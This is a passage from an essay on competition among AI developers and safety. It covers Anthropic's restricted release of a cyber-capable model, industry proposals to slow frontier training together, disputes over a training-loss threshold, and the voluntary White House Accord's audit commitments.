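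Better evidence might come from internal records of launch decisions, like the company documents the Federal Trade Commission obtained for its study of cloud partnerships. If a developer repeatedly shortened its tests after learning of a competitor's launch date and restored them when it was ahead, it would be hard to dismiss competition as the cause.

### Evidence that caution can pay

Anthropic's growth is the obvious objection to the claim that developers lose business by taking care over safety. The company has presented itself as safety-focused since 2021, and its revenue has overtaken OpenAI's. Businesses also have reason to pay for reliability. A bank that lets an agent work on its records wants it to follow instructions, protect customers' data and report its failures.

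Anthropic's success shows that a safety-focused company can win a large share of the market. But many of its best customers are programmers who like how well Claude writes code, and they might have bought it from a company with no particular interest in safety. Anthropic's success does not show that customers paid for the safety work, or that the company did as much of it as it would have without competitors.

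Claude Mythos Preview is a better example because Anthropic turned away possible customers. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair weaknesses in their software. TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic withheld the model from the general public because it could carry out cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was adding another 150 organisations by early June.

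Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. The limited release probably impressed large customers and governments too. These benefits meant that Anthropic gave up less by being careful, but they don't make the concern about cyberattacks less real. It also helped that the danger was easy to explain to banks and software companies, which were among the likely victims. A developer might find it harder to justify a delay over a danger that nobody has yet seen.

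The training pauses of September 2026 suggest that a frightening incident can change what companies compete on. Fortune observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, later wrote that its pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI still launched several new models that September, despite the pause.

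Competition for employees may also encourage caution. Dario Amodei wrote in November that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in the practice. He also wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that this was sometimes true but said that at other times Anthropic had not done the right thing. Mowshowitz also worried that applicants might praise a practice just to get a job, and that Anthropic's example encouraged others to build dangerous AI as well as to copy its safety measures.

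### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of pausing the development of leading AI models. According to TRT World, the company argued that a pause would work only if several major companies in several countries stopped at the same time, under rules that everyone could check. Officials in the White House and others in the industry accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to slow its competitors. An analysis from Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days earlier.

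In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, and Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

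On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Anthropic would begin on its own by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

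Anthropic's position therefore combines a promise it can keep alone, to use outside evaluators, with a slowdown that needs other developers to join. Using outside evaluators is a relatively small burden, and they could later show whether other companies were keeping an agreement. Anthropic could lose customers if it actually slowed down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as happens in the two-developer example when both test.

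A joint slowdown would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed one. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but did not think the industry should regulate itself. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back new products may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

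The companies would also need a way to measure progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using a score for how wrong a model's text predictions are after the first stage of training. He proposed that no company go beyond an agreed score until its methods for monitoring AI behavior reached a set standard. OpenAI's own score had fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics.

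Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that each company measures its score on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. A limit on early training could also push companies to do more of the later training, in which a model earns rewards for successful answers, and Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score, about 0.904, but o1 did much better on Anthropic's index of overall ability, with 142.5 against 127, because of what happened after early training. Even companies that want to slow down together could easily disagree about what counts as keeping the agreement.

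### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, assign a team to make sure the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

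*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force added deadlines of 31 December for the companies to hire their auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines make it easier to notice that a company has done nothing, but the accord contains no penalty for missing them.

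Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a developer gains as much as before from going faster. The accord leaves every company free to decide how quickly to develop its models. Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work or do it better. In Gan's model, some of that benefit disappears as developers speed up, though the model cannot predict how well real auditors will do their job.

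An audit can influence a developer's customers and competitors only if they learn what it found. The accord does not require companies to publish the results. If auditors reported serious failures publicly, customers could avoid careless developers, and a careful developer would have more reason to believe that its competitors were also being careful. An auditor also needs enough independence to deliver bad news to the company that hired it. Financial auditors are also hired by the companies they audit, and this conflict of interest is one reason governments regulate them.
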